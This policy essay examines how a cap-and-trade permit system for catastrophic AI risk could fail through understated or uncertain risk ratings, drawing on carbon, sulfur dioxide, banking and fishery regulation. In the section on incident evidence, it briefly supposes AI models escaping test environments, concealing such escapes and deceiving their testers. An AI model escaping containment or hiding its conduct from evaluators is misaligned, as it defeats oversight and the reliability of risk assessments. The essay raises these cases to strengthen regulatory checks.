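The mean is the right statistic for a cap on probability. Suppose an assessor thinks a model's yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent. The median is 0.1 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe, given what the assessor knows, is the mean, 0.37 percent. Adding up medians like this one would understate the total risk. In the case of understated ratings, medians adding up to 80 permits would correspond to a mean risk of 2.1 percent. The choice of statistic could therefore account for most of the factor of three, without any mistake or dishonesty.

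The gap depends on how uncertain the assessor is.

| 90% interval around a median of 0.05% | Mean ÷ median | Permits by the median | Permits by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 each way | 1.25 | 5 | 6 |
| Factor of 10 each way | 2.7 | 5 | 13 |
| Factor of 30 each way | 8.5 | 5 | 42 |

Developers could fairly object to using the mean. With an interval of a factor of ten each way, the true value has a 76 percent chance of being below the mean, so a developer could correctly say that its model is probably safer than its rating. The mean also depends heavily on the highest values in the range, which are the hardest to judge.

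*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. An authority that converted such a survey into permits would require more than three times as many if it used the mean instead of the median. However, these figures show disagreement between people rather than one assessor's uncertainty, and they concern AI in general rather than one model in one year.

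Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their answers had a median of 10.0 percent and a mean of 10.2 percent. An assessor who used language models instead of human experts would therefore get nearly the same figure from either statistic. But the models' agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are more accurate than the experts', since their answers probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys.

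Ratings based on the median may fall furthest below the mean for the most capable models, because human experts' uncertainty may grow with capability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated the risk from AI-assisted ransomware at three levels of AI capability, the highest of which involved abilities that nobody had yet observed. Their estimates became more heavy-tailed at higher levels, which means that extreme values carried more weight. Estimates from experts simulated by a language model did not show this pattern.

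### How permits favor underestimated models

Ratings that are correct on average can still understate the total risk, because developers decide which models to release after seeing the ratings. Suppose four models each have a true risk of 10 permits and would earn their developers €80 million apiece. The assessor rates them at 3, 6, 14 and 17 permits, which averages 10. If a permit costs €7 million, only the models rated 3 and 6 are worth releasing. Their developers surrender 9 permits for a true risk of 20.

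*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes the general problem. In one example, three options are equally good, and each has an estimate that is right on average but has an error with a standard deviation of one. If someone picks the option with the highest estimate, it will on average turn out 0.85 standard deviations worse than estimated. Similarly, if someone picks the option with the lowest estimated risk, its actual risk will on average be higher than estimated.

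Permits can go unused even if nobody cheats, because developers can choose which version of a model to release after seeing its risk rating. Suppose ten developers each prepare three versions of a model, all with a true risk of 10 permits, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 3 permits. Each developer expects permits to be expensive, so it releases the version with the lowest rating, which averages about 7.5 permits. Together the developers need about 75 permits for a true risk of 100. If the authority has issued 100 permits, about a quarter are left over.

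The effect is smaller when the options really differ. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations when neighboring options are one standard deviation apart (the original article gave 0.22), and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The true risks of different versions of one AI model probably vary much less than an assessor's estimates of them, so the effect could be close to its maximum.

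*Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the same bias in randomized experiments. It distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and the winner's true value from the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. The first gap matters more for a risk cap because it is the risk that the ratings miss.

There is evidence of such selection in a real permit market. In the first phase of the American sulfur dioxide program, only the dirtiest large generating units had to take part, but their owners could bring in other units voluntarily. The volunteered units received allowances based on their fuel use and emission rates in the 1980s. In *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, a paper from the late 1990s, Montero found that 182 of 620 eligible units joined in 1995. Most of them would have emitted less than their allocation anyway. In his main comparison,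 the predicted chance of joining was 32 percent for an average unit and 84 percent for an otherwise average unit whose excess of allowances was one standard deviation larger.

The volunteers received about 250,000 more allowances than they would have needed without the program, although regulators had tightened the allocation rule to prevent this. Some also joined because they could cut emissions cheaply, and Montero estimates that the volunteers cut about 226,000 tons. In his cost-benefit analysis, the harm from the unneeded allowances tends to outweigh the savings from these cuts, although the voluntary rule had only a small effect on the market as a whole. An AI cap would probably be compulsory, but developers would still choose which models to release.

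A similar effect could determine which developers grow. Behn and colleagues found that German banks that used their own risk models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends mandatory insurance for AI developers partly to reduce the winner's curse. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it. Similarly, a developer who underestimates a model's danger is more likely to build it.

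Once the permit price reaches zero, a high rating costs nothing, so selection through permit costs stops. By then, that selection may already have helped create the surplus.

### The argument from the first phase

The European experience supports a warning about AI if several claims hold in both markets:

1. The authority has to set the cap from estimates. European governments had no verified emissions for most plants, and an AI authority would have no measured probabilities.

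2. People who supply information gain from errors in one direction. Ellerman and Buchner describe an incentive to resolve doubts in favor of higher emissions, though they warn against exaggerating its role. An AI developer would want low ratings once it had to buy permits. The bank study is better evidence for this than the carbon market.

3. The likely error is larger than the cut the authority wants. In Europe, a planned cut of about 1 percent was smaller than ordinary forecast errors. A 10 percent cut in AI risk would be tiny compared with an estimate uncertain by a factor of ten. This would not have to be true of AI, since the authority could demand a much larger cut.

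4. Surplus permits remove the reward for reducing further. This follows from how permit markets work, provided nobody expects a later shortage. The damage could be smaller for AI, because developers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, whereas most plants had little reason besides the allowance price to avoid emitting carbon dioxide.

5. Later measurements reveal the error. Europe had them within sixteen months. For AI this claim is false, which makes the warning more serious, because a loose cap could last for years without anyone being able to prove it.

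The first four claims show that an AI cap could fail to bind, but not that it probably would. A cautious assessor might overestimate the risk from models. Permits would then be expensive and developers would protest, so overestimates are more likely to attract attention than underestimates.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that AI has few participants. Christoph notes that a handful of firms dominate the development of the most advanced models, while the European market began with about 11,400 installations. An assessor could spend months with each developer instead of relying on thousands of forms, which is a good reason to expect missing records to cause fewer baseline errors.

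Averaging does little to reduce errors in judging the models. If ratings are typically off by 50 percent, independently of each other, the total for 11,400 plants of equal size would typically be off by about 0.5 percent, while the total for five equal models would be off by 22 percent. A mistake in a method that the assessor uses for every plant or model would not average out in either market.

Having few participants also makes the price harder to interpret. If five developers need 22 permits each and the authority has issued 100, they are 10 short and the price is high. If one developer then withdraws its model, 12 permits are left over and the price falls to near zero. A developer could also drive the price up by hoarding permits to raise its rivals' costs.

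Another objection is that Europe could make up for a year with a loose cap, but nobody can make up for a catastrophe. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a tonne avoided later prevents about as much harm as an extra tonne in 2005 causes. This difference is real, but until a catastrophe happens, a risk budget adds up in a similar way. Three years at an annual risk of 2.4 percent followed by seven at 0.4 percent give a 9.6 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years, about the same as ten years at 1 percent.

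The authority can make this correction only if it discovers the excess before a catastrophe happens. If ratings were understated, it would see 20 idle permits and have no reason to tighten the cap. A catastrophe in the second year might leave nothing for stricter limits in the fourth year to protect. It would therefore be dangerous to copy Europe and rely on learning from a failed trial to fix a loose AI cap.

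A stronger objection is that the authority could avoid most of the baseline problem by counting something other than risk, such as computing power, as Christoph proposes. But his multiplier for safeguards is still an estimate, so changing how evaluators set the multiplier could loosen the cap, just as a new rating method could.

Christoph answers such concerns by pointing out that bank regulators already manage risk weights despite the danger that banks will game them. The comparison is apt, because a supervisor can count a loan exactly while its risk weight depends on an estimate. But it is not very reassuring, because Behn and colleagues found that capital requirements matched actual losses least well under the version of the rules that let banks estimate the most, including how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted.

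Dropping the multiplier would make the permits fully countable, but the cap would no longer limit risk directly. Developers might learn to train more dangerous models with the same compute. The authority would also have to decide which compute to count. Bornstein and Bedi would cap only the compute used to run models for consumers, because they fear that a limit on all compute would harm research. That may suit their aim of efficiency, but a developer could train a dangerous model without using any permits.

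### What a near-zero price can mean

A near-zero permit price shows that developers do not expect to run short of permits. As with surplus carbon allowances, the cause could be real reductions or a generous cap, but with risk permits it could also be risk ratings that are too low. Distinguishing a safe industry from a generous cap would require evidence from outside the market.

A change of method is the easiest possibility to check. Suppose the number of permits needed falls from 110 to 55 in a year. The assessor can apply the new method to last year's models, unchanged. If the result is also 55, the new method explains the whole fall. If it is still 110, changes in the models in use explain it. If it is 80, the method accounts for 30 permits and changes in the models for 25. This comparison keeps anyone from mistaking a new method for progress in safety, but it doesn't show which method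 is right.

Detecting understated ratings is harder. One way would be to compare the official ratings of some models with those of assessors whose figures do not affect permits, much as German researchers could compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower. If the second ratings were consistently higher, the official ones would be suspect. Agreement would be less informative, since both groups could have overlooked the same scenario.

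Prices in other markets could also help check the ratings. Interest rates predicted loan defaults in Germany better than the banks' official estimates did, according to Behn and colleagues. For AI, the closest equivalent might be the premium an insurer charges a developer. If permits were almost free while premiums kept rising, that would be a reason to recheck the ratings. But Trout expects AI to pose risks too large for private insurers, and a premium reflects only the losses an insurer would have to pay.

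The most direct evidence would come from smaller incidents that happen often enough to count. A rating calculated from a series of steps toward catastrophe implies a rate for the early steps. Suppose the ratings are based on two serious escapes from a test environment a year across the industry, and six occur. If the assumed rate were correct, six or more would occur in fewer than 2 percent of years, so the assessor should raise the estimate for that step. A year with no escapes would be evidence of lower risk, but weaker evidence if models or developers could conceal them. Assessors also can't use incident counts to check the estimate for the last step to catastrophe, because nobody has observed that step.

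Nuclear regulators face a similar problem, because their calculations may leave out unknown ways a plant could fail. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide for operators who want to change a licensed plant, says that risk calculations should not be the only basis for judging whether the layers of defense remain balanced. Operators must also use traditional engineering analysis and consider whether one cause could disable several safeguards at once.

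An AI developer could offer comparable evidence by showing that its safeguards would still work if a model had deceived its testers. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown how to give high safety guarantees for large language models. Until someone does, an authority would have little basis for treating unused permits as proof that the industry is safe.

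## What a reserve could and could not correct in an AI risk market

Unused permits are little evidence of safety, but an authority could remove a surplus whatever its cause. The EU's Market Stability Reserve has done this with carbon allowances since 2019, withholding some from auction whenever the European Commission counts a large enough surplus. In a simple version for AI, the authority would auction permits valid for one year, count those not surrendered by the end of it, and sell that many fewer the next year.

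| | Inflated baseline | Understated ratings | New rating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits issued | 126 | 100 | 100 |
| Permits left over | 36 | 20 | 45 |
| Permits issued next year | 90 | 80 | 55 |
| True risk of the models in use | 0.9% | 2.4% | 0.55% or 1.1% |
| True risk if developers had used every original permit | 1.26% | 3% | 1% or 2% |

If the baseline was inflated, the authority withdraws the 36 idle permits, leaving exactly the 90 that developers need. Anyone who wants to release another model must now pay somebody else to reduce risk, so permits have a price again. The authority still doesn't get the 10 percent cut it originally wanted, which would require lowering the total to 81 permits.

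With understated ratings, the authority withdraws 20 permits and 80 remain. This stops developers from adding models that would raise true risk to 3 percent, but the models already in use still have a true risk of 2.4 percent. To meet the 1 percent cap, the authority would have to cut the number of permits to 33, but it has no reason to do so based on the count of idle permits. The market looks healthier than before because every permit is in use and the price is positive. If developers gradually switch to models whose true risk is four times their rating, true risk will rise to 3.2 percent under the same 80 permits.

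After the method changes, the rule removes the 45 permits that developers no longer need because of the lower ratings. A more direct repair would be to convert the permits: if the new method halves the ratings of last year's models, the authority can also halve the number of permits. Developers then need 55 permits and only 50 exist, so they still have to make the cut of about 9 percent that the old method required.

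The EU's actual rule is weaker, because firms keep the allowances they have banked and the reserve takes only part of the surplus. Suppose the authority plans to issue 126 permits every year, developers need 90 and can bank the rest, and the reserve withholds permits equal to 24 percent of the surplus. After the first year it withholds about 9 permits. Developers still receive 27 more than they need in the second year, so the surplus grows from 36 to 63. It keeps growing towards 150, where 24 percent of the surplus equals the yearly excess of 36. The EU avoids this outcome partly because its cap also falls every year.

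The EU's reserve also releases allowances when the surplus is small or the price rises very fast. That would be hard to defend for catastrophic risk. Suppose the authority has stored the 36 permits and the developer of a powerful new model needs 30. Releasing them would let total risk rise from 0.9 to 1.2 percent just when developers are introducing something unfamiliar. Permanently cancelling the permits would prevent this, but the authority then couldn't release them if an assessor overestimated the risk of a harmless model. It could correct the rating instead.

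Europe's reserve began operating 14 years after its carbon market opened, and AI models change much faster than that. Between 30 June and 1 September 2026, Anthropic published safety reports for three releases and raised its alignment risk rating once. On the EU's calendar, a permit left idle in July 2026 would enter a count in mid-2027 and could affect auctions as late as August 2028, when developers would probably have replaced the models concerned. An AI authority could act sooner because it would not have to wait for a year of measured emissions. It could count idle permits on the day an assessor changed a rating, though its reserve would still depend on the same ratings.

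### Withdrawing permits after real reductions

Permits also go unused when developers make their models safer. If the authority then withdraws those permits, it takes back part of the reward for that work, an effect economists call a ratchet. Ellerman and Buchner noted a similar problem in carbon markets, where adjusting plants' allowances after the fact "would remove at least some of the incentive to abate". They also observed that American emissions markets have always produced unexpected abatement. A reserve that withdrew every surplus would therefore often remove permits freed by real reductions.

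The size of the ratchet depends on whose permits the authority withdraws. Suppose five developers each receive 20 free permits a year and need all of them. One then adds a safeguard that permanently lowers its model's rating from 20 permits to 10. It can sell its spare permits for €2 million each, because its rivals want to save them for larger models.

| What the authority does from the second year | Permits the developer can sell over five years | Income |
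|---|---|---|
| Withdraws nothing | 50 | €100 million |
| Withdraws 10 permits a year, two from each developer | 42 | €84 million |
| Withdraws 10 permits a year from this developer alone | 10 | €20 million |

A safeguard that costs €60 million is worth adding if the developers share the withdrawal of permits, but not if the authority takes all the withdrawn permits from the developer that added the safeguard. Sharing works less well in a concentrated market, because a developer that receives 40 percent of all permits loses 4 of every 10 it frees, while a typical European plant would lose very few.

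Doing nothing also weakens the reward, because a growing surplus eventually pushes the price to zero. On balance, withdrawing permits from the common pool does less harm than leaving a large surplus. Auctions do this automatically, since the authority sells fewer permits to everyone.

### How fishery limits allow for uncertainty

A reserve changes the number of permits but can't correct a rating that is too low. Fishery managers deal with a similar problem when they set catch limits, because they can't count the fish in the sea. American law requires them to allow for scientific uncertainty. On the Pacific coast, scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, the largest catch that would not amount to overfishing that year. Managers then multiply it by a factor below one:

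catch limit = estimated overfishing limit × exp(σ × z).

Here σ (sigma) measures the uncertainty of the estimate on a logarithmic scale. P\* ("P-star") is the chance managers accept that their limit is above the true overfishing limit, and z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share P\* of the area to its left. If P\* is 50 percent, z is zero and managers leave no margin. If P\* is 40 percent, z is about −0.25, and with a σ of 0.36 the factor is 0.913, so managers cut the limit by about 9 percent.

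The Pacific Fishery Management Council recommends catch limits for its region. According to its *Fact Sheet*, scientists determine σ, and the Council chooses P\* as a matter of policy. For groundfish, which live near the seabed, P\* may not exceed 45 percent. An AI authority could divide the work the same way, with assessors judging how uncertain a rating is and elected officials deciding how much of that uncertainty the public should bear.

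The method depends on how scientists measure σ. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, compared repeated assessments of 17 fish stocks. Fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks, gave estimates of its 1985 spawning population that ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Across the 17 stocks, assessments of the same stock varied by about 37 percent, twice the average error of 18 percent reported in the latest assessments.

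| | Error within the latest assessment | σ from repeated assessments | Cut if P\* is 40% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkblotched rockfish | 13% | 0.10 | 3% |
| Pacific whiting | 28% | 0.29 | 7% |
| Yelloweye rockfish | 14% | 0.49 | 12% |
| Shortspine thornyhead | 9% | 0.92 | 21% |
| All 17 stocks | 18% (average) | 0.36 | 9% |

The shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water fish, had one of the smallest errors within its latest assessment but the largest disagreement between assessments. The population estimate changed greatly after scientists changed an assumption about which sizes of fish the nets catch. If managers had used only the error within the latest assessment, the cut would have been about 2 percent instead of 21 percent.

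Ralston and colleagues recommended a single σ of 0.36 for all the stocks, since three assessments of one stock are too few to show how uncertain its estimate is. This makes the cut larger than necessary for stocks scientists understand well and too small for the most uncertain ones. Ralston and colleagues also call their σ a lower bound, because it leaves out errors in forecasts and in the estimated safe rate of fishing.

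The Council's scientists later raised σ and made it increase with each year since a stock's last assessment, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS 2019). Stocks that scientists rarely assess therefore get larger margins. When there are too few data to calculate a margin, managers can use a fixed one. The Gulf of Mexico Council's *ABC Control Rule* (2011) sets the default catch at 75 percent of the overfishing limit.

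### What happened when a catch limit became expensive

The shortspine thornyhead also shows how a margin can shrink when it costs firms money. After a new assessment, managers cut the yearly limit from 2,030 tonnes in 2024 to 815 tonnes in 2025. NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2024) had already loosened the policy choice behind the margin, raising P\* for this fish from 40 to 45 percent for 2025 and 2026. With a σ of 0.36, that change alone would reduce the margin from 9 to 4 percent.

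The lower limit was clearly binding. The price of tradable thornyhead quota rose by about 233 percent on one trading platform, according to the Federal Register's *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Emergency Action* (2026). Because thornyheads swim among other species, some crews stopped fishing to avoid exceeding their quota. Industry representatives complained at four Council meetings in 2025. The Council asked for new projections, which used actual catches for 2023 and 2024 instead of the higher catches scientists had assumed. The new projections showed more fish left in the sea.

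In January 2026 managers raised that year's limit from 825 to 897 tonnes, based on the new projections and a smaller margin for scientific uncertainty. NMFS (2026) later extended the emergency limits to the end of the year. The increase was more than a concession to industry, since the new data were better and the limit stayed below the estimated overfishing limit. But new data on fish numbers don't by themselves justify a smaller margin for uncertainty. AI developers facing expensive permits would probably also press for smaller margins, and there would be no equivalent of actual catches to settle the argument.

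### Adding a margin to risk ratings

For AI, the margin has to raise the rating instead of lowering a limit:

rating = median estimate × exp(σ × z),

where z is now positive. An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten each way, with 90 percent confidence, has a σ of 1.40, almost four times the value for fish.

| Accepted chance that true risk exceeds the rating | Multiple of the median if σ is 0.36 | Multiple of the median if σ is 1.40 | Permits if the median is 5 and σ is 1.40 |
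|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45% | 1.05 | 1.19 | 6 |
| 40% | 1.10 | 1.43 | 7 |
| 24% | 1.29 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 5% | 1.81 | 10 | 50 |

For the more uncertain estimate, setting the rating at the mean accepts a 24 percent chance that the true risk is higher. A fishery-style choice of 40 percent would give a rating only about half the mean, which is too low even without any extra caution. Being 95 percent confident that the rating is high enough requires a rating of ten times the median.

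A margin could correct understated ratings. Suppose the ratings that add up to 80 permits are medians with a σ of 1.40. Using means instead raises the total to 213 permits. If only 100 permits exist and developers cut every model's risk in proportion, true risk falls from 2.4 to about 1.1 percent. If ratings are instead set at 95 percent confidence, the total is 800 permits, and developers must remove seven-eighths of the risk. True risk then falls to 0.3 percent, well below the 1 percent the authority was willing to accept, but developers might have to withdraw useful models to cut risk that far.

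Adding a separate margin for every model can also make the total too cautious. If ten models each have a median of 5 permits and a σ of 1.40, their 95 percent ratings add up to 500. If the errors are independent, the total has a 95 percent chance of being below roughly 300, because all ten estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once. If every estimate shares the same mistake, 500 is correct. The right figure is probably between the two, since assessors tend to use similar tests and scenarios.

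A uniform margin would be unfair to developers of well-understood models. If a model's median risk estimate is 5 permits and assessors know the risk to within a factor of 1.5, its developer needs 8 permits at 95 percent confidence. Multiplying every median by ten would require 50. A margin that depends on uncertainty avoids this and gives developers a reason to pay for better evidence. With a median of 5, narrowing the range from a factor of ten to a factor of three each way lowers the requirement from 50 permits to 15, which saves €70 million a year at €2 million a permit. The developer would still save money if better evidence raised the median to 8, since it would then need 24 permits.

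The same reward could tempt developers to make an estimate look more precise than it is. The thornyhead's record is a good reason to measure σ by comparing independent assessments rather than accepting the range in a single report. But assessors who share data and methods may agree and still be wrong. Ralston and colleagues acknowledge that repeated fish assessments use much the same data.

Banerjee and Raju include a comparable rule in their system for monitoring AI. The rule requires each part's risk to stay within its budget over a set future period with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of a breach the operator accepts. This works only if the estimated chance of a breach is well calibrated, which nobody can check directly for catastrophes.

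### Discounting uncertain reductions

In American water-quality trading programs, a sewage plant can pay farmers to limit fertilizer runoff instead of cleaning its own discharge further. Engineers can measure the plant's discharge, but they have to estimate most runoff from fields. Regulators therefore often add a margin, requiring more than one pound of estimated reduction, commonly two, for every pound the plant discharges above its limit.

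Suppose an AI assessor rates a model at 50 permits and estimates that a new filter would lower this to 30. With a ratio of two to one, the authority credits half of that reduction and lowers the rating only to 40. This protects the public if the filter works only half as well as estimated. But at €2 million a permit, the developer saves €20 million instead of €40 million, so it would reject a filter that costs €30 million, even if it worked as well as estimated. The ratio should therefore fall as evidence about a safeguard improves. The ratio also doesn't correct the original rating of 50, which may be too low.

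### Rating models before issuing permits

Europe could have avoided much of its first surplus by collecting a year of verified emissions before it issued any allowances. An AI authority could start with a trial year in which assessors rate every model but developers need no permits. In the inflated-baseline case, closer examination would lower the total from 1.4 to 0.9 percent before the sale, and the authority would issue 81 permits instead of 126.

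If developers expect free permits in proportion to their ratings in a trial year, they will want high ratings that year, just as some European firms had reason to keep emissions high. Auctioning the permits removes most of that incentive. The authority could also avoid using a baseline by choosing the cap directly, much as Campos and colleagues want regulators to set a risk tolerance. That cap might exceed current risk, but only because the authority had decided to accept that much.

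Rating models before release need not delay them by much. Campos and colleagues point out that developers can describe risk scenarios and plan safeguards before the final model exists, which leaves mainly testing for the end. A trial year would do little to correct understated ratings, because it would still produce estimates rather than measurements. But it would provide ratings from a time when a low figure saved nobody any money. If the same models received much lower ratings once permits became expensive, the authority would have good reason to suspect bias, as researchers did with German banks.

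### Issuing fewer permits at first

The authority could also sell permits in batches. Suppose it plans to issue 126 because of the inflated baseline, but sells only 70 in January. By September auditors have found that developers need 90, so it sells another 11 and stops at 81. This is easier to defend than withdrawing permits later, because nobody has to give one back. Developers surrender permits only at the end of the year, so the small first sale need not force anyone to shut down a model in spring.

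Selling permits in batches also helps when the assessor changes methods, because the authority can adjust the permits it has not yet sold. It helps with understated ratings only if new evidence, such as a series of serious incidents, arrives in time. However, developers planning a model can't be sure how many permits will be available. They would probably also press the authority to sell the rest, as the fishing industry pressed for a higher catch limit.

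### Expiring permits

Permits that expire limit the damage from a new rating method. With unlimited banking, developers who save 45 spare permits in each of two years can surrender 190 in the third. If permits are valid for only one year, developers can never use more than 100 in a year. Expiry keeps a temporary rating error from adding to the risk allowed in later years, but it does not correct the ratings.

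If the ratings were reliable, there would be little reason to forbid banking unused permits, because two years at 0.55 percent followed by one at 1.9 percent add up to the same 3 percent as three years at 1 percent. The case for making permits expire depends on doubt that the unused ones represent risk developers avoided.

Expiry also has a serious drawback. If spare permits can't be used later, even a small surplus can push the price to zero, as in Europe's first phase. An authority could compromise by letting developers carry over a fraction of their permits, or by letting permits last two years and converting them whenever the method changes. It could also charge developers if a model's rating rises after release.

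### Setting a minimum auction price

A minimum price deals with the main weakness of expiring permits. Suppose the authority refuses to sell any permit for less than €1 million. If the baseline is inflated, developers buy the 90 permits they need and the other 36 stay unsold. The cap is still loose, but a developer saves €1 million for every permit's worth of risk it removes, so it has a reason to add safeguards that cost less than that, even before the authority discovers its mistake.

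The minimum price works only if developers have to buy permits at auction. If they received permits free, or had banked many from earlier years, they could trade them among themselves below the minimum. The laboratory experiment in which price limits worked better than a quantity rule is modest evidence for a minimum price.

When ratings understate risk, a minimum price preserves only part of the incentive to reduce it. If true risk is three times the rating, a developer pays €1 million for 0.03 percentage points of true risk instead of 0.01. The developer also gains nothing from a safeguard against a danger the assessor has overlooked. If a new method halves the ratings, developers' bills also halve unless the authority doubles the minimum price.

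Choosing the minimum price would be difficult. If a catastrophe would cause €10 trillion of damage (an invented figure), one permit would allow an expected loss of €1 billion a year, a thousand times the €1 million in the example. A minimum price of €1 billion might stop most releases. A much lower price could still make many basic safeguards worth paying for, but developers would bear only a small part of the cost of the risk they created.
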